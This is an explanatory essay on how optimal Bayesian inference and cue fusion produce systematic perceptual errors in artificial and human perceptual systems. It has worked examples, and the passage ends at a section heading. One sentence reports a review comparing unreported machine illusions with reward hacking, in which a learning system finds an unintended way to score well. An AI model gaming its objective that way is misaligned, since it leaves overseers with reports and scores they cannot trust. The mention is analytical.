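# Perceptual illusions from optimal inference in artificial perceptual systems, and how to detect them

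## What an illusion is in a machine, and what "optimal" means

The ventriloquist effect is an illusion in which people hear a sound as coming from something they can see moving, although its source is elsewhere. A performer talks with still lips while a puppet's mouth opens and shuts, and the audience hears the voice at the puppet. The same effect in a cinema makes voices seem to come from the actors' lips instead of the loudspeakers.

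In *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, Alais and Burr (2004) found that either sense can capture the other, depending on which is more precise. One common explanation had been that vision simply captures sound. They presented brief blobs of light together with clicks, up to 10 degrees apart, and had observers judge where each pair lay. Observers placed the event near the light when the blob was small and sharp, near the click when the blob was blurred over some 60 degrees, and near the middle for blobs in between. A rule that weights each sense by its precision predicted these results closely. Averaged over six observers, judgements from both senses together were also more precise than judgements from the better sense alone. The mistake a ventriloquist's audience makes is thus a by-product of a rule that usually improves hearing and sight.

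An artificial perceptual system is any machine that estimates something about the world from sensors. Examples include a speech recogniser, a robot that tracks its own arm, and a vehicle's navigation filter. Many of these machines combine several sensors, and engineers often choose the combination rule because it minimises average error. In principle, a machine that fuses a camera and a microphone would also place a ventriloquist's voice at the puppet if it weights the two sensors by their precision, because the same weights applied to the same readings give the same answer in a brain or a computer. Establishing whether real machines do this, and for this reason, is harder and requires some definitions.

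### A small example

A sensor reading rarely determines the state of the world. Geisler and Kersten (2002) point out in *Illusions, perception and Bayes* that a circle tilted away from the viewer and an ellipse seen face-on can project exactly the same image. They describe the standard way to choose between such interpretations, the "ideal observer" of Bayesian decision theory. The theory applies to any cue, meaning a measurement that carries information about the quantity to be estimated.

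Suppose a conference-room unit must turn towards whoever is speaking. Seat A is straight ahead, at 0 degrees, and seat B is 10 degrees to the right. The person in seat A does 80% of the talking, so the prior, the probability of each state before the current measurement, is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A microphone reports one seat or the other and is right 70% of the time, whoever speaks. If it reports B, the likelihood, the probability of that report given each possible state, is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which gives 0.24 for A and 0.14 for B. Rescaling these to sum to one gives the posterior, 0.63 for A and 0.37 for B, so A is still the more probable speaker even though the microphone reported B.

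Where the unit should point depends on the loss function, which sets the penalty for each possible error. If only picking the right seat matters, the unit should always point to seat A, which is more probable whatever the microphone reports. The unit is then right 80% of the time, against 70% for one that follows its microphone, but it is wrong every time the person in seat B speaks. If the penalty grows with the square of the angular error, the unit should point to the posterior mean, which is the average of the two positions weighted by their posterior probabilities. This is 3.7 degrees when the microphone reports B and 1.0 degree when it reports A.

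If we apply such a rule to many repeated measurements with the speaker fixed, the average error is the conditional bias, and the variance measures how far the estimates scatter around their own average. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

| Rule | Bias when A speaks | Bias when B speaks | Variance (square degrees) | Overall mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the microphone | +3.0° | −3.0° | 21.0 | 30.0 |
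| Choose the more probable seat | 0° | −10.0° | 0 | 20.0 |
| Posterior mean | +1.8° | −7.1° | 1.5 | 14.3 |

The posterior mean has less than half the squared error of the raw microphone, and its biases for the two people cancel when each is weighted by how often that person speaks. But the unit still misses the person in seat B by about 7 degrees on average. It can also be wrong with high confidence. When B speaks, the microphone reports A three times in ten, and the posterior probability of A is then 0.90. Such bias also arises beyond the two-seat room. *Bias and variance of the Bayesian-mean decoder* derives it for the posterior mean more generally when noise is small, and finds that one part comes from the prior and another from the precision with which the system encodes the signal.

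An optimal estimate has the smallest expected loss under a stated prior, likelihood and loss function. Expected loss is an average, so an optimal estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate in any particular situation. Authors also differ in what they minimise. Alais and Burr call a combination optimal when it has the lowest possible variance. That criterion makes sense for weighted averages of unbiased cues, but not for estimators in general, because a rule that ignores its microphone has zero variance, as the table shows.

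The assumptions matter just as much in research on human vision. In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) built a velocity estimator that assumes initial measurements are noisy and slow motions are more common than fast ones. It reproduced a wide range of the errors people make about moving patterns. Geisler and Kersten took this as a sign that such illusions can be "optimal adaptations rather than mistakes". They also noted that the exact shape of the prior was still an educated guess, and that a different loss function can change the optimal estimate. For example, if the posterior has one tall narrow peak and one low broad peak, the best estimate may be at the broad peak when the loss function penalises small errors only lightly.

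### What counts as an illusion

An illusion in a machine is a systematic, repeatable error caused by how the system combines cues and expectations. An error here is a mismatch between the system's output and the true state of the world, so the definition doesn't depend on whether machines have experiences.

Random noise also causes errors, but these vary from one repetition to the next, so averaging over many repetitions removes them. Averaging does not remove the unit's error about seat B. A faulty sensor, such as a microphone with one dead channel, can also err in the same direction every time, but replacing it fixes the problem. An illusion persists even when every part works to specification.

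Illusions also differ from adversarial inputs, which someone has computed to make a network give a wrong output, often with changes too small for people to notice. An illusion can arise from an ordinary scene without an attacker, although someone who knows how a system weights its cues could stage one deliberately, roughly as a ventriloquist does.

Illusions are hardest to separate from other errors in the case of hallucination, which is output from a generative model (one that produces text or images) that has no support in its input. If a model reports a dog in a picture of an empty room because its training data made dogs likely in such rooms, a strong expectation has outweighed a cue, and the mechanism is close to that of an illusion. If the model invents a citation without any sensory evidence, it has no cue to combine with an expectation, so the term "illusion" does not fit. *Illusions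 in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition, describing a visual illusion as a mismatch between a stimulus and how it is perceived, and counts hallucinations and sensitivity to single pixels as illusions specific to AI. That definition suits a survey of how human and machine vision differ, but it is too broad for finding causes, since hardening a network against tampered pixels would not help the person in seat B.

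### Three sources of error

Even under the narrower definition, errors that look alike can have quite different causes.

Some illusions remain even when the system's model of the world is right. The conference unit has the correct prior, the correct figure for its microphone's reliability and exact arithmetic, but it still misses seat B. Another cue would help. Putting more weight on seat B in the loss function would also help, but it would make the unit worse for seat A.

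Model mismatch is a difference between the world and the assumptions under which an estimator is optimal. If the unit is moved to a room where both people talk equally often, the rule of choosing the more probable seat is right only 50% of the time, which is worse than using the microphone alone. The mean squared error of the posterior mean doubles to 28.6, whereas an estimator with the correct prior would reach 21. The prior is wrong here, and better knowledge of the room would fix it.

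Finally, a system may have the right model but compute the answer badly, because of a programming bug or an approximation that saves time. In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argue that in complex tasks this kind of error accounts for more of the variability in animal behaviour than noise does. Their example is a politician who receives weekly approval ratings from two polling companies, one sampling 900 people and the other 100. The best estimate weights them 0.9 and 0.1. If the politician takes the plain average instead, the estimate varies by about 2.6 percentage points from week to week rather than about 1.5, even though no noise has been added. Beck and colleagues think approximation is unavoidable in complex tasks, because the process that turns objects, lighting and viewpoint into sensory signals is too complicated to invert exactly.

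Their category, suboptimal inference, includes more than bad computation. The politician in the example averages the polls because of a false belief that the samples are equal in size, which is a mismatch. A politician who knew the sizes but averaged anyway to save effort would be approximating. The polling example concerns scatter, not bias, but wrong weights also produce systematic errors when two cues disagree in a consistent direction, because the estimate then leans too far towards the less reliable cue.

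The ventriloquist effect can result from mismatch or from a correct model, depending on what the model includes. Combining sight and sound makes sense if both come from one event, and Alais and Burr encouraged that assumption by asking their observers to imagine a ball hitting the screen. At a puppet show the assumption is false, so a system that always assumed a common source would have a mismatched model. A system that allowed for separate sources and correctly rated them as rare could still place the voice at the puppet. This would be an error of a correct model, because the same inference gives the right answer in the far more common case where the moving mouth is the one talking. People seem closer to this second system. *The Ventriloquist Illusion as a Tool to Study Multisensory Processing* reports that the strength of the effect depends on the relative reliability of the two cues and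 on the expectation that they come from the same event.

An experiment on machines shows why the outward error alone is not enough to identify an illusion. *Seeing Sound, Hearing Sight* (Jia, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that locate sounds in photographs with 15 people. In one condition, a bark came from the position of a cat while a silent dog sat elsewhere in the picture. People did worse than when sight and sound agreed but stayed above chance, while a leading network called IS3 fell almost to chance. Retraining IS3 on simulated stereo sound improved it, but a misleading object in the picture still hurt its performance more than the absence of any matching object did, much as a ventriloquist's puppet misleads an audience about where the voice comes from.

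Yet this is probably not optimal ventriloquism. With a blank picture, people could still locate the sound to some extent, while the retrained network dropped to chance, although its stereo input carried the direction. When a picture held several medium-sized objects of the right kind, the network picked one of them in 89.5% of cases, but picked the one making the sound in only 14.3%. People scored 99.1% and 63.9%, and random guessing would find the one making the sound 9.1% of the time. The network had learned to use sound to identify what kind of object to look for, but hardly used it to locate the source. Jia and colleagues suspect that this comes from the original training data, which favoured large objects in the middle of the frame, and from single-channel sound, which lacks the differences between two ears. Relying on the picture works well on such material but fails in scenes where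 the sound matters. That points to mismatch, though the experiment cannot rule out that the retrained network also makes poor use of its stereo input.

### The warning of 2020

The review *Optimality and Limitations of Audio-Visual Integration for Cognitive Systems* (Boyce et al., 2020) most directly raises the concern that optimal fusion might itself mislead machines. It starts from human illusions in which one sense alters another. In the McGurk effect, a person who sees lips form one syllable while hearing another often hears a third. In the rubber-hand illusion, someone strokes a visible dummy hand and the participant's own hidden hand at the same time, and the participant comes to feel that the dummy is theirs. In the sound-induced flash illusion, a single flash accompanied by two or more beeps looks like several flashes. Researchers have fitted Bayesian models to the flash and rubber-hand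 illusions with some success, and have proposed a related account of the McGurk effect. Boyce and colleagues infer that a machine using the same computations could produce the same artefacts.

Boyce and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, "no illusory percepts have been reported in specific-purpose artificial systems". The term "specific-purpose" matters because some researchers had deliberately tried to give robots human-like responses to conflicting sights and sounds. *A Neurorobotic Experiment for Crossmodal Conflict Resolution in Complex Environments* (2018), for instance, included a study of how 33 people decide which of four avatars a sound comes from. Boyce and colleagues suggested that illusions go unreported in specific-purpose systems because engineers give such a system a definite objective, treat any departure from it as a failure or a bug, and most likely do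 not publish it. They compared this with reward hacking, in which a learning system finds an unintended way to score well on its objective.

The explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test, since we would expect a lack of reports whether such errors were common or absent. The review also points to another possible explanation. Most artificial systems of the time processed each sense separately and combined the results late, often from a single snapshot, whereas people combine signals earlier and accumulate evidence over time. Machines built that way might not have produced the human illusions. Boyce and colleagues also describe the hazard of training an autonomous vehicle in one environment and then moving it to another, but this is a case of model mismatch, which can harm any estimator, optimal or not.

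In 2020, they therefore claimed that nobody had reported such errors in purpose-built machines, and conjectured about why. A single documented case would refute the claim. If engineers did publish one, they may have called it "bias", "inconsistency" or "overconfidence", and a search for illusions would miss it.

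## How prior expectations produce predictable errors

The conference-room unit had only two seats to choose between, but most quantities that machines estimate, such as speeds, distances and angles, vary continuously. The textbook case for these combines one noisy measurement with a bell-shaped prior. It can be solved exactly, so an engineer could calculate the direction and size of the resulting error in advance.

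### Shrinkage towards the prior

Suppose a sensor measures how fast an object moves along a line, in degrees of visual angle per second, with rightward motion positive and leftward motion negative. The measurement m is the true value s plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². The prior for s is also Gaussian, with mean μ and variance τ². Bayes' rule then gives a posterior proportional to

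exp(−(m − s)² / 2σ²) × exp(−(s − μ)² / 2τ²)

The combined exponent is quadratic in s, so the posterior is Gaussian too, and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (m − s)/σ² = (s − μ)/τ², and solving for s gives

estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The weights are proportional to the inverse variances, as in the polling example, with the prior added as another source. *Slow and Smooth* (Weiss and Adelson, 1998) illustrates this with an observer who combines two messengers' reports of the outdoor temperature with knowledge of what is typical for the season. The prior acts like a third messenger who gives the same report every day, so its effect never averages out.

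If the true value stays fixed at s, the measurements average s and the estimates average ws + (1 − w)μ. Subtracting s gives the conditional bias:

bias = −(1 − w)(s − μ)

Prior expectations pull estimates away from the true value and toward the prior mean, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. This bias grows in proportion to the distance between the true value and the prior mean.

If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the noise has standard deviation 5, then w = 100/125 = 0.8. At any fixed speed s, the estimates have variance 0.64 × 25 = 16 and squared bias 0.04s².

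| True speed | Average estimate | Mean squared error of the optimal estimate | Mean squared error of the raw measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 25 |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 15 | 12 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 16 | 32 | 25 |
| 30 | 24 | 52 | 25 |
| Averaged over the prior | 0 | 20 | 25 |

Averaged over the prior, the optimal estimate lowers the mean squared error from 25 to 20. But it does worse than the raw measurement for objects moving faster than 15 in either direction, which make up about 13% of objects under this prior. *Bayes estimators* (Hoff, 2013) gives the general formula for this crossover point. When the prior mean is zero, the crossover is the noise standard deviation times √((1 + w)/(1 − w)), or 5 × 3 = 15 here.

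The system's stated confidence doesn't reveal the problem, because the posterior standard deviation is about 4.5 whatever the sensor reads. A 95% interval built from it contains the true speed 95% of the time on average over the prior, but about 97% of the time for stationary objects and only about 75% of the time for objects moving at 30.

If the noise standard deviation doubles to 10, w drops to 0.5, and the average estimate for an object moving at 10 drops from 8 to 5. Fog or dim light could cause this without any change in the object's speed.

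A tester can correctly find the system biased or unbiased, depending on whether they group the records by true speed or by output. When an object repeatedly moves at 10, the system's outputs average 8, which is 2 too low. But across all the occasions when the system outputs 8, the true speeds average exactly 8, so grouping by output shows no bias.

### Why an optimal estimate cannot be unbiased

Under squared loss, no rule can match the low average error of a Bayes estimate and also be unbiased, except in degenerate cases where the expected loss is zero and the estimate is never wrong. *A Note on Bayes Estimates* (Bickel and Blackwell, 1967) extends this earlier theorem to a wider class of loss functions and gives counterexamples that show its limits.

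*From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) compares the variance of an estimate with the variance of the truth to show why the posterior mean is biased. An unbiased estimate equals the truth plus an error uncorrelated with it, so it must vary more than the truth. In the paper's example, the true speeds have variance 100 and the raw measurements have variance 125. The variance of the truth is the variance of the posterior means plus the average variance that remains after measurement, so the posterior mean must vary less than the truth. In the example, these two parts are 80 and 20. The same estimate can't vary both more and less than the truth, so the posterior mean can be unbiased only if the error is zero.

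The posterior mean improves on the raw measurement by discounting variation that noise probably caused. The sensor cannot separate the noise in a high reading from the speed of a fast object, so the discount applies to both.

The one exception involves improper priors, whose probabilities have no finite total. Consonni and Veronese, in *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors*, state the result for proper priors, which have probabilities that sum to one, with a finite mean, and then study improper ones. The simplest improper prior is equally high along an infinite line, which corresponds to an infinite τ² in the formula above. This makes w equal to 1 and removes the bias, but also removes all the benefit of having a prior.

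The bias that the theorem predicts can be small. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the average estimate for the object moving at 10 is 9.98. Some biases, however, are incompatible with a correct model. *Repulsion from the Prior* (2017) shows that a posterior mean computed with the right prior cannot be too high at every true value, and that the estimates cannot vary more than the true values. So a speed sensor that overestimates every speed, across the range of situations it was built for, has a wrong model, a faulty part or an arithmetic error.

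### A program that underestimates motion

The velocity estimator of Weiss and colleagues applies this kind of shrinkage to moving images. It also has to deal with the aperture problem. When a long straight edge moves behind a small window, only the motion perpendicular to the edge is measurable, because sliding the edge along its own length changes nothing in the window.

The derivation begins with brightness constancy, the assumption that points in the image move but keep their brightness. For small movements this gives an equation for each location:

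Ix·vx + Iy·vy + It = 0

Here vx and vy are the horizontal and vertical velocity, Ix and Iy are the rates at which brightness changes across the image in those directions, and It is the rate at which brightness changes over time at a fixed location. A program can compute all three rates from successive frames. But one equation cannot determine both vx and vy, and every location along a straight edge gives the same equation, so the edge is consistent with any velocity along a line in the space of possible velocities.

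The next assumption is that measurement noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Velocities that nearly satisfy the equation are then nearly as likely as those that satisfy it exactly, so the line of possible velocities becomes a fuzzy band. At a corner, where edges of different orientation meet, the likelihood is instead a compact spot around the true velocity.

The preference for slow motion takes the form of a Gaussian prior centred on zero velocity, with standard deviation σp. Weiss and colleagues multiply this prior by the likelihoods from all locations, assuming that the noise is independent and that everything in the image moves together. The most probable velocity then solves two linear equations:

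(ΣIx² + λ)·vx + (ΣIxIy)·vy = −ΣIxIt

(ΣIxIy)·vx + (ΣIy² + λ)·vy = −ΣIyIt

The sums run over image locations, and λ = σ²/σp² is the only quantity the user has to choose.

For vertical stripes drifting sideways, these equations reduce to the true speed multiplied by ΣIx²/(ΣIx² + λ). This fraction is the weight w from the simple case, with σ²/ΣIx² as the effective noise variance. Halving the contrast halves every brightness gradient, which doubles the effective noise standard deviation. So if w is 0.8 at full contrast, the estimated speed of a pattern moving at 10 degrees per second is 8 degrees per second at full contrast and 5 at half contrast. People also judge low-contrast patterns to be slower, and Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

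Direction errors appear when a shape has edges of more than one orientation. For example, a rhombus might move straight to the right at 10 degrees per second. In a narrow rhombus, the two pairs of edges might face 35 and 55 degrees above the horizontal, and in a fat one 5 and 85 degrees. The following results come from solving the equations for the edges, ignoring the corners, with λ set to a thousandth of the high-contrast sum of squared gradients. Low contrast is a tenth of high contrast.

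| Shape | Contrast | Estimated direction | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | High | 1° above horizontal | 9.8 |
| Narrow | Low | 31° above horizontal | 6.6 |
| Fat | High | Horizontal | 10.0 |
| Fat | Low | 2° above horizontal | 8.3 |

The edges of the narrow rhombus face almost the same way, so they provide precise information about motion in that direction but very little about motion at right angles to it. The prior shrinks the less certain component much more than the other, which turns the estimate away from the horizontal. The edges of the fat rhombus provide about equally good information about both components, so the prior lowers the estimated speed but barely changes the estimated direction.

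People make the same errors as the program. Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of moving low-contrast rhombuses, from thin to fat, and asked them to indicate the direction of motion with a cursor. The reported direction moved gradually towards the true one as the shapes became fatter, and the program's estimates closely matched these reports once its single parameter was set to a suitable value. Increasing or decreasing that parameter tenfold changed the size of the program's errors but not their pattern. No setting makes the program more accurate for thin rhombuses than for fat ones, or at low contrast than at high.

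Plaids, which are two striped patterns laid over each other and moving together, have a similar explanation. In some plaids, the true direction lies outside the range between the directions the two sets of stripes seem to move when each is seen alone. One observer saw low-contrast plaids of this kind move about 55 degrees away from their true direction, and the program also erred towards the average of the two stripe motions. Earlier theories needed different rules for different cases. In some they averaged the two motions, and in others they found the one velocity consistent with both. With the prior, a single computation shifts between these answers as contrast and shape change.

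This estimator is a program that computes velocity from the brightness values in images, and none of its steps depends on neurons. A robot running it would misjudge the velocity of a faint, narrow rhombus for the reasons in the table, so artificial systems can produce errors of this kind. However, Weiss and colleagues built the estimator as a model of human vision, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim by Boyce and colleagues that nobody had reported illusions in purpose-built machines.

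Deleting the prior would remove the systematic error but make the estimates much noisier. In the low-contrast narrow case, with σp at 10 degrees per second, the estimates would average the correct velocity, but the badly measured component would have a standard deviation of about 18 degrees per second, nearly twice the typical speed of anything in the scene. Keeping the prior reduces that component's mean squared error, averaged over velocities drawn from the prior, by more than three quarters.

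The estimator also fails when parts of the image move at different velocities. Weiss and Adelson's version estimates a separate velocity at each location, using a prior that favours slow velocities that vary smoothly across the image. This lets it handle rotation and account for another human error. A nearly circular ellipse seems to change shape when it rotates rigidly, while people correctly see an elongated one as rigid. Weiss and Adelson attribute the illusion to the same estimation strategy.

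### How well the slow-motion prior fits people

The program makes human-like errors, but people may make them for a different reason. Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for their prior. They also reported two findings that the basic model does not predict. When people compare two patterns, the apparent speed of the fainter one depends almost linearly on the ratio of the contrasts and hardly at all on their overall level.

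Adding a curve that converts physical contrast into perceived contrast improved the model's fit. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, object that Weiss and colleagues gave no justification for this curve except that it helped. The objection is fair for the version that Weiss and colleagues found by numerical search. But they also cite another team that measured the curve for each observer in a separate contrast task, put it into the model and found general agreement with the observers' speed judgements.

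The prior is harder to measure, because a strong prior with little noise can produce the same bias as a weak prior with a lot of noise. Stocker and Simoncelli (2005), in *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, separated the prior from the noise. If the prior is smooth, the bias is approximately the slope of its logarithm multiplied by the noise variance. They had people compare drifting patterns at speeds from 1 to 12 degrees per second. They estimated the noise from the smallest speed difference people could reliably detect, and the difference in bias from the speeds at which two patterns of different contrast seemed equal. They then divided out the noise to get the slope of the prior's logarithm.

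For both observers whose results they present, the prior favoured slow speeds but had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. It approximately followed a power law, with probability proportional to speed to the power −1.4. Under a Gaussian prior, the pull on the estimate grows steadily with speed, whereas under a power law with the same noise it weakens. The large errors for fast objects in the worked example are therefore due in large part to assuming a Gaussian prior.

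This recovered prior describes the expectations implied by people's behavior, which may not match how often each speed occurs. Stocker and Simoncelli note that the distribution of motion on the retina is hard to measure because eye, head and body movements alter it. It is therefore unclear whether human speed errors come from a correct model or a mismatched one.

Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, gave the model a harder test by having six people compare patterns at three contrasts and four speeds over five days. The model fitted reasonably well, accounting for 78% of the variance, but it didn't capture how the effect of contrast changed with speed. At high speeds, contrast had a weaker effect on apparent speed when both patterns had low contrast, and a stronger effect when both had higher contrast. A single prior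 applies at all contrasts, so it cannot produce both trends. Adding a model of how neurons respond to speed improved the fit, which suggests that part of the effect comes from how the visual system measures speed.

Some experiments have even found that fast patterns look faster at low contrast, which a prior that always favours slower speeds cannot explain. However, this reversal has not replicated consistently. One researcher reported it, could not reproduce it in a later study and then found it again with other colleagues. Sotiropoulos and colleagues saw no reliable reversal in any of their conditions. There is better evidence that the effect weakens at high speeds than that it reverses.

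### Biases away from the prior

Other human errors go in the opposite direction from what simple shrinkage predicts. A nearly vertical line looks more tilted than it is, although vertical and horizontal lines are especially common in natural scenes, so a prior should make it look closer to vertical. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) lists this among many findings that seem hard to reconcile with optimal inference. It also lists the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, although people expect smaller objects to be lighter.

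*A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts* (Wei and Stocker, 2015) offers an explanation for biases of this kind. Efficient coding is the hypothesis that a system with limited capacity represents common values more precisely than rare ones. Noise then varies across the scale, unlike in the simple Gaussian case. A measurement of a slightly tilted line could have come from a line closer to vertical, where measurements are precise, or from one further away, where they are noisier. The noisier values are compatible with a wider range of measurements, so the likelihood has a longer tail on that side, which draws the estimate away from vertical.

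For small noise, the bias of the posterior mean is approximately the sum of two terms:

bias ≈ σ²(s) × (slope of the log prior) + (slope of σ²(s))

Two biases shift the estimate. One pulls it towards more probable values, and the other pushes it towards values where noise is greater. Suppose that prior probability falls by 10% per degree of tilt away from vertical, and that the system allocates precision so that the noise standard deviation is inversely proportional to the prior. At a tilt where the standard deviation is 2 degrees, the noise variance is 4, and the pull towards vertical is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 degrees. The variance rises by about 20% per degree, so the push away from vertical is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 degrees. The net error is 0.4 degrees away from the prior's peak, even though the system uses the right prior and computes the posterior mean correctly.

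This explanation also limits how freely a modeller can fit the data. In *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood*, Wei and Stocker point out that Bayesian models normally leave the prior and likelihood unconstrained, so a modeller can adjust either one. Under efficient coding, the distribution of stimuli determines both. They report that the resulting model accounts for errors in perceived tilt and that its predicted neural responses match those measured in the primary visual cortex. The neural match is evidence separate from the behaviour they wanted to explain.

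*Visual-haptic weight illusions are explained by efficient coding* (Bays, 2024) proposes a related account based on the strong correlation between size and weight in everyday objects. The weight case is less settled than orientation. Rahnev and Denison also mention illusory surfaces that people see clearly even though existing optimal models make them improbable, and efficient coding doesn't obviously explain these.

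Artificial systems can also show biases away from the prior, since the two-term formula applies to any system that measures common values more precisely. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) reports biases in both directions in an artificial system that learns through competition between networks. An engineer who expects every prior-driven error to be towards the most common value could therefore misdiagnose a machine with a compressed internal representation.

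### The dispute over whether optimality explains illusions

Bowers and Davis argue that researchers can choose priors, likelihoods and loss functions after seeing the data, so a Bayesian model can fit almost any result. Speed perception is one of their main examples. When other experiments found that fast, faint patterns could look faster, Stocker and Simoncelli replied that their model could fit such data with a prior that rises again at high speeds. Bowers and Davis object that only the data would motivate such a prior. They also doubt that a single prior favoring slow motion would be optimal, since an observer could expect different speeds from an oncoming car and a leaf in the wind.

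Rahnev and Denison add a mathematical version of the charge. They cite the complete class theorem to argue that, for any likelihood, loss function and decision rule, some prior makes the rule optimal. This claim is slightly too strong, because the usual theorem covers only rules that no other rule matches in every case and beats in some. For example, the rule "add three to the measurement" is not the posterior mean under any proper prior with a finite mean, since its estimates would be too high on average. But the theorem still covers such a variety of rules that we learn little from showing that behaviour is optimal under some prior, unless there is separate evidence for that prior.

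Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that the critics confuse a framework with the models built in it. Nobody can falsify the general idea of Bayesian inference, just as nobody can directly falsify the idea that brains are networks of simple units, but specific models make predictions that can fail. They add that other kinds of model have at least as many adjustable parts, and that those in Bayesian models are unusually easy to see. They also deny that Bayesian models are usually meant to show that people are optimal. In their view, the optimal solution helps explain why people behave as they do, much as aerodynamics helps explain how birds fly without describing their muscles.

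The history of the slow-motion prior gives some support to both sides. The single-prior model made a prediction that failed when Sotiropoulos and colleagues found opposite trends at low and high contrast. This counts against the charge that such models can't be falsified. But a rising prior proposed only to fit a conflicting result would have been the kind of adjustment that Bowers and Davis describe.

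Geisler and Kersten recommend measuring the prior in the world before fitting any behaviour. They cite a model that used the statistics of edges in natural scenes to predict how well people detect contours against complex backgrounds. Rahnev and Denison go further, proposing that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and instead build observer models in which the prior, likelihood, loss function and decision rule are separate hypotheses, each needing its own tests.

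In *Credo for optimality*, Stocker agrees that data should decide between models but thinks it would be premature to give up the assumption of optimality. He argues that the assumption lets researchers derive quantitative predictions before running an experiment, and that it led his own group to efficient coding when they found biases in the unexpected direction. This is a good argument for using optimality to generate hypotheses, but it is weaker evidence that any particular illusion comes from optimal inference, because researchers can nearly always look for another constraint that would make a puzzling error optimal.

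Most of this dispute concerns brains, whose priors researchers have to infer from behaviour. In the program of Weiss and colleagues, the prior is the number λ, so anyone can change it, rerun the same images and see the errors grow or shrink as the equations predict. The explanation therefore holds for the program even if it is wrong for people. Trained neural networks are more like brains in this respect, because nobody writes their priors down.

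## How combining conflicting cues produces errors

A prior pulls an estimate towards what a system expects. A second sensor can likewise pull the estimate towards its own reading, which causes an error whenever the two sensors are responding to different things. The mathematics is close to that of shrinkage, with the second sensor's reading in place of the prior.

### The reliability-weighted average

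Suppose a flash of light and a burst of sound both come from position s. A camera reports v, which is s plus noise with variance σv². A pair of microphones reports a, which is s plus noise with variance σa². The two noises are independent and average zero. Fusion combines the cues into one estimate:

estimate = w × v + (1 − w) × a

The weights sum to one, so the estimate is right on average whatever w is. Its variance is

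w²σv² + (1 − w)²σa²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wσv² = (1 − w)σa², and therefore

w = σa² / (σv² + σa²) = (1/σv²) / (1/σv² + 1/σa²)

Each cue's weight is its reliability divided by the total reliability. Putting this w back into the variance gives

variance = σv²σa² / (σv² + σa²) = 1 / (1/σv² + 1/σa²)

The cues' reliabilities add, so the fused estimate is more precise than the better cue alone. The gain is largest when the cues are equally reliable, and the standard deviation (SD) then falls by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. When one cue is much better, adding the worse one hardly improves precision.

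The formula for the variance does not include the readings v and a, so a system that uses it will report the same precision whether the two readings agree or differ widely.

### Experiments on sight, touch and hearing

Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, credit Ernst and Banks with showing in 2002 that adults combine cues in this way. Four observers judged the height of a raised bar, about 55 mm tall, that they could see through stereo glasses and feel between finger and thumb. Motorised devices simulated the feel of the bar, so the experimenters could make its felt height differ from its seen height by up to 6 mm. They could also make sight less reliable by scattering the dots that made up the picture.

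Observers first judged height with each sense alone. They could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5% by touch and 4% by sight with a clear picture, but they needed a difference of 20% with the noisiest picture. These thresholds are proportional to the noise SD, so the formula predicts that sight gets about 82% of the weight with a clear picture and about 15% with the noisiest. When observers used both senses, their judgements shifted from the seen height towards the felt height as the picture got noisier, much as predicted, and their precision was also close to the prediction. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial and each presentation lasted one second, so observers must have set the weights within that second. None of them noticed that the seen and felt heights ever differed.

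The ventriloquist experiment by Alais and Burr used the same logic. Observers located a click with an SD of about 6 degrees, a sharp blob of light with an SD of about 1 degree, and the most blurred blob with an SD of about 20 degrees. The formula then gives sight 97% of the weight for the sharp blob and 8% for the most blurred one, which accounts for the reversal with blurred lights. When observers could locate the blob about as well as the click, using both senses improved precision by a factor of 1.425 over the average of the two senses alone, compared with the 1.414 that the formula predicts.

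The reversal required enough blur to make most scenes unrecognisable, partly because the clicks carried only one of the cues people normally use to locate sounds. Alais and Burr estimate that about 10 degrees of blur would be enough with natural hearing. They discuss an earlier experiment by Battaglia and colleagues, in which vision got more weight than the formula predicts. The conflict in that experiment always went in the same direction, so observers may have adapted to it, whereas Alais and Burr's observers had trained extensively on the sound task. The formula is therefore well supported for practised observers and small conflicts, but less so outside those conditions.

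### A light and a sound

Now suppose the light is at 0 degrees and the sound is at 10 degrees. The camera has an SD of 1 degree and the microphones 5 degrees. For simplicity, assume both readings equal the true positions. The light gets 25/26 of the weight and the sound gets 1/26, so the fused position is 10/26, or about 0.4 degrees. The fused variance is 25/26, so the reported SD is about 0.98 degrees.

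A system that always fuses its cues (forced fusion) estimates that both the light and the sound are at 0.4 degrees. This is nearly right for the light but misplaces the sound by 9.6 degrees, almost ten times the SD the system reports. Its 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 2.3 degrees, far from the sound at 10 degrees. The microphones alone would have located the sound correctly on average, with an SD of 5 degrees that accurately reflected their error.

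The arithmetic and the noise figures are correct, but the assumption of a single source is false. If there were one source, the difference between the two readings would have a variance of 1 + 25 = 26, and the readings would differ by 10 degrees or more only about 5% of the time. The conflict is therefore evidence against a single source, but the formula doesn't use it. This is the same model mismatch as at the puppet show. The experiments on people didn't expose it because the experimenters kept the conflicts small. In the touch experiment, the seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11%.

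### Estimating whether there is one source

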